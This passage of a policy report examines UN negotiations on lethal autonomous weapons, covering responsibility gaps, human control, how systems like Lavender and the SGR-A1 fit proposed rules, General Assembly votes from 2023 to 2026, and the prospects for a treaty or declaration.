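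Residual control makes it hard to assign blame. De Roucy-Rochegonde draws on the philosopher Robert Sparrow's idea of a responsibility gap, in which an autonomous system causes harm and no identifiable person can fully answer for it. For the school in Minab, she asks whether responsibility lies with the operator who authorised the strike, the algorithm that proposed it, the engineer who trained the model or the supplier of the outdated data. Under the December rolling text, states and individuals remain responsible because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". That directs a court to states and individuals, but it doesn't ensure that the court will find someone who knew enough to be at fault.

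This is a problem for a rule based on human control. If the rule only requires a person to approve each attack, an army can comply by putting an officer in front of a screen for a few seconds. The army would then have a record of human approval, even though the machine had in practice made the choice.

Those who want a treaty reply that the rule can require much more than an approval. The ICRC told delegations that the detailed measures on human judgement and control "must not be lost", because they show armies how to exercise both. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. Stop Killer Robots (2026) called users' functional understanding of a system a key part of meaningful control. By this it means roughly that users know what the weapon will do in a given setting, even if they cannot follow every calculation.

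Limits on area, duration and targets are a good way to deal with time pressure. They mainly shape decisions made before the mission, when a commander still has time to think, and they apply even if nobody can react fast enough during the attack.

This approach works less well when a system is opaque. De Rochegonde's study described a "cliff effect", in which a small departure from the expected scenario abruptly changes a system's behaviour, and reported that researchers could not prove that a deep-learning program would respect the properties they had specified. A commander can set sensible limits for such a system and still be wrong about what it will do within them. The July draft addressed this with standards on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but the GGE deleted them in September. The chair said the final text still requires that people can understand the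 use and anticipated effects of the weapons. The new instrument would have to specify how an army shows that they can.

### Three cases

The classification below is this report's own, because the GGE's texts do not sort named weapons into tiers. The classification assumes that the September text kept the substance of the December prohibitions.

| Case | GGE text | Red Cross version | French version |
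|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 sentry gun, firing by itself | Regulated | Prohibited | Regulated if it stays under orders |
| Drone that selects and attacks alone | Regulated, or prohibited if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects | Prohibited if it targets people or is unpredictable; otherwise regulated | Prohibited outside the chain of command; otherwise regulated |
| Lavender | Outside both tiers | Outside both tiers | Outside both tiers |

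The SGR-A1 meets the GGE's definition even though nobody has used it to fire by itself, because the definition depends on capability. The gun would be fairly easy to regulate, since it stands still and covers a known strip of ground. The Red Cross doesn't consider this enough, because the gun targets people, and one of them might be a North Korean soldier walking south to surrender. De Roucy-Rochegonde suggested in 2022 that similar automated turrets could protect a French tank deployed in hostile territory by eliminating any intruder within a security radius. She cautioned that the army would have to know the surroundings very well to be sure that no civilians or soldiers out of the fight were there, but the Red Cross's proposed ban would prohibit such turrets even with that precaution.

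The drone is harder to classify because its tier depends largely on how an army uses it. If it has a narrow target list and flies briefly over an empty valley, it belongs in the regulated tier. If it roams over a town for hours, its user probably cannot anticipate the effects, and the use is prohibited. Under the Red Cross version, the classification would also depend on what the drone is programmed to target. Kokhanovskyy's account concerns soldiers, but a drone programmed to attack vehicles can kill the people inside even if its target profile doesn't include people.

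The rules do not cover Lavender, because it does not select and engage targets without human intervention. It proposes human targets, an operator approves them, and a separate weapon carries out the strike. Humanitarian law still governs the attack, but none of the special limits apply. The measures against automation bias do not apply either, although Lavender is de Roucy-Rochegonde's main example of that bias.

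There is a case for leaving Lavender out, because the CCW deals with weapons and a definition broad enough to include Lavender might also cover much of the ordinary software that armies use to analyse intelligence. But leaving it out creates an unfortunate incentive for armies to keep an operator who has only a few dozen seconds for each target, since connecting Lavender directly to an armed drone and removing the operator would bring the combination under the rules.

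## The General Assembly resolution and the prospects for binding rules

The UN General Assembly in New York passed resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons with more than 150 votes in favour while delegations in Geneva were arguing over where to put the word "human". Every UN member has one vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions are recommendations, so a government can support one without taking on any obligation.

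### What resolution 78/241 asked for

Austria introduced the first of these resolutions in the autumn of 2023 with a group of 43 states, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The draft went to the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the Assembly votes. Egypt told the committee that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The committee approved the draft on 1 November, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December.

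The French text of the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (2023), has only four operative paragraphs. The Assembly stressed that the international community must urgently address the concerns these weapons raise, "in particular" through the GGE. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on how to address those concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to submit a substantive report the following year. It also asked him to invite contributions from the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session.

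None of this opened negotiations or bound any state. The Assembly did not define the weapons, prohibit any of them or call for a treaty, and it gave a new task only to the Secretary-General.

The preamble is stronger on the dangers, listing a new arms race, a lower threshold for starting conflicts, and proliferation, including to armed groups. But it also mentions that new technologies might sometimes help protect civilians, which military powers could welcome. The reference to the GGE probably also helped win votes, because governments that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva could vote yes without agreeing to move it to New York.

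### A majority in New York, a veto in Geneva

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). The United States, Britain and France voted in favour. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and the countries that abstained included China, Iran, Israel and Turkey.

Abstentions don't count towards a majority in the Assembly, so the resolution had the support of 97% of the states that voted for or against it. The same vote would have defeated it in Geneva, where the CCW decides by consensus. All four opponents are parties to the CCW, and an objection from any one of them, such as Mali, would have been enough to block it.

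The comparison needs care, because governments behave differently when their vote can't stop anything. In November 2023, between the committee's vote and the Assembly's, Russia and India let the CCW parties give the GGE its mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, which was arguably a bigger step than asking for a report. Objecting would have ended the work and drawn blame, whereas voting no in New York had few consequences for them.

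Voting yes also committed a government to little. The United States voted for resolution 78/241, but by 2026 it was one of the two main opponents of binding rules. France voted for it too, but went to the Review Conference wanting a document that was only partly binding. The 152 votes are good evidence that governments wanted to keep discussing these weapons, but a poor guide to how many would sign a treaty.

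### From the 2024 report to the vote of October 2026

Secretary-General António Guterres had taken a position before the Assembly asked for his report. In October 2023 he and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law, and he urged states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported. He wanted the treaty finished by that date, which is much more ambitious than opening negotiations by then.

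Guterres repeated the call in his August 2024 report, which drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, some of which wrote jointly, and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. Because the Assembly had asked for the full range of views, the report shows how widely governments differed as well as what many of them wanted.

Three further resolutions followed.

| Year | Resolution | Yes votes in committee | Yes votes in the Assembly | Main addition |
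|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164 | 152 | Report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161 | 166 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156 | 164 | Request that the CCW complete the elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | – | 163 | – | – |

The consultations under resolution 79/62 took place in May 2025. They were the first such talks to include all states, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) pointed out. More than sixty UN members do not belong to the CCW and so have no say in its decisions. The consultations let these states present their views, but the talks were informal and could not produce a negotiated text.

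In 2025 the Assembly came closer to asking for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes resolution 80/57 as a call to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Opposition also grew slightly. Three states voted against the 2024 draft in committee. Five voted against the 2025 draft there, and six voted against the resolution when the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

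The United States was also hardening its position on related subjects. In November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing two other resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had supported the general one a year earlier. Both 2025 resolutions passed in committee, the first by 166 votes to 5 and the second by 115 to 8.

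The First Committee voted on autonomous weapons again in October 2026, a few weeks before the Review Conference. Stop Killer Robots reported the result in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. At least 33 of the 163 were not on the campaign's August list of 130 treaty supporters.

In 2023, Guterres wanted states to finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that in November, in a video message to the Review Conference, he urged delegates only to move towards negotiating one. States agreed only to "elaborate" a text by 2028.

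### De Roucy-Rochegonde on the prospects

De Roucy-Rochegonde was a guest on the France Culture radio programme *Cultures monde* on 2 November 2026, two weeks before the conference. Ifri's notice of the broadcast, *Armes autonomes, un sursaut contre les "robots tueurs"?*, gives the theme but none of her remarks. Neither the notice nor her 2026 article contains a judgment on resolution 78/241 or a forecast for a treaty. Her 2024 book, published the year after the Assembly's vote, is the most likely place to find her view of the resolution.

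She has expressed hopes for AI governance in general. *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, a February 2025 paper listed on her Ifri profile, came out just before an international AI summit in Paris. Its summary says the summit could be an unprecedented chance to agree on a global framework for AI. The paper concerned AI as a whole, so it can't be taken as a forecast about weapons.

De Roucy-Rochegonde's 2026 article is gloomier, and parts of it bear on the prospects for binding rules, though she doesn't apply them to the talks. She describes competition over AI between powers that fear falling behind technologically as much as they fear confrontation. She mentions Replicator, an American programme launched in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems, and Russia's tests of its Marker combat robots in Ukraine. She adds that China has made "intelligentised" warfare the goal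 of its military modernisation. Governments with programmes like these have a lot to give up, or at least to explain, if they accept limits.

She also writes that young companies in Ukraine develop in months what would take a traditional arms programme a decade. Her example is Swarmer, whose AI-coordinated drone swarms have been at the front since spring 2024. At that speed, a text due in 2028 could be out of date before any state ratifies it. The risk is smaller for limits on area, duration and targets, because an army can apply a twenty-minute limit to newer drones just as easily.

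### Three possible outcomes

States could end up with a protocol to the CCW, a treaty negotiated elsewhere, or a political declaration.

| Outcome | Who must agree | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | All 128 parties, in the sense that none objects | Only parties that then accept the protocol |
| Separate treaty | The states that choose to negotiate it | Only states that join |
| Political declaration | The governments that endorse it | Nobody, in law |

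Most supporters of a treaty have first sought a protocol to the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. By September 2026 the number had grown to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The main objection to a CCW protocol is that opponents can strip out its substance before allowing it to pass. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed from the November decision at Russia's insistence. Defenders of the CCW reply that a modest protocol accepted by the main military powers would do more than a strict one they ignore. But those powers could still decline to join after supporters had made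 concessions.

States negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, after its parties had failed to agree on them. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines without banning anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and they finished it the following year. In 2006 a CCW Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions. Norway launched the Oslo Process a few months later, and the participating states adopted a convention in May 2008.

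Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to take the same route outside the CCW for autonomous weapons. Whether they do so, he thinks, depends on the results of the work in 2027 and 2028 and on their political will. The option may also help them in talks inside the CCW, since Russia and the United States can't veto a process they haven't joined.

If a draft on autonomous weapons fails in Geneva in 2028, its supporters could take it to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty in March at a UN conference that worked by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The 130 states on the campaign's list make up just over two thirds of the UN's 193 members.

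The main objection to leaving the CCW is that the leading military powers would stay away, as the United States, Russia, China and India did from the landmine and cluster munitions bans. Supporters reply that a ban can stigmatise a weapon and so influence governments that never sign. Events since 2023 weaken that argument. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine that year, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

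Autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than landmines. A government can destroy its landmines in front of observers, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. A treaty would still change the behaviour of members that intend to comply, and it would give campaigners and courts in those countries rules to enforce.

No government could block a political declaration drafted outside the CCW, because each would decide only for itself whether to join. The United States launched one on military AI and autonomy in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. A declaration adopted within the CCW would need consensus, but it would fit the American preference for guidelines over binding rules.

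Critics object that governments could sign a declaration, carry on as before and then claim that the problem was solved. Supporters reply that a declaration could come quickly and cover practical matters, such as testing and operator training, on which armies might accept detailed guidance but not legal duties. Even agreement on a declaration isn't assured. The United States and Britain declined to sign a non-binding statement on AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, which the summary of de Roucy-Rochegonde's paper had presented as a reason for some hope.

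A declaration also does little about the time pressure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes, because an army will slow down only if it has some assurance that its enemies will too. A treaty provides somewhat more assurance than a declaration, but the difference may be small without a way to inspect software.

### Armed groups

All three outcomes are agreements between governments, but governments are no longer the only users of armed drones. De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that only 10 non-state armed groups had access to them in 2010. In 2025, 469 groups used drones in attacks across 17 countries, and 58 of those groups did so for the first time. She concludes that the spread of AI-enhanced weapons is escaping all control.

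The figures don't show how many groups have autonomous weapons, because they cover drones, many of which people may have flown by remote control. They also compare access to drones in 2010 with their use in attacks in 2025, and the article gives no source for them. The average of almost 28 groups per country suggests that the total includes many small militias. Even so, groups that already have drones and pilots could acquire autonomous drones much more easily than groups starting from nothing. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in November 2026 that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible.

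De Roucy-Rochegonde also cites a July 2026 report by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, according to which the jihadist group Boko Haram now uses AI systematically, for everything from propaganda to making explosives. She expects similar cases among other terrorist groups. The Boko Haram case is better evidence that armed groups can adopt AI than that they will build weapons that choose their own targets.

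International law formally covers such groups. A 2001 amendment extends the CCW's rules to civil wars in states that have accepted it, and the rules bind every party to the conflict. But a militia has no seat at the Geneva talks and little reason to follow rules it did not help make, especially if it already attacks civilians.

States can do more about supply. They can restrict exports, guard their stockpiles and require manufacturers to check who is buying. These measures could keep armed groups from getting the more capable systems, though they won't stop a group from converting commercial drones with freely available software. The GGE deleted its paragraph on manufacture and transfer in September 2026, so anyone who wants the new instrument to restrict supply will have to negotiate that part again.
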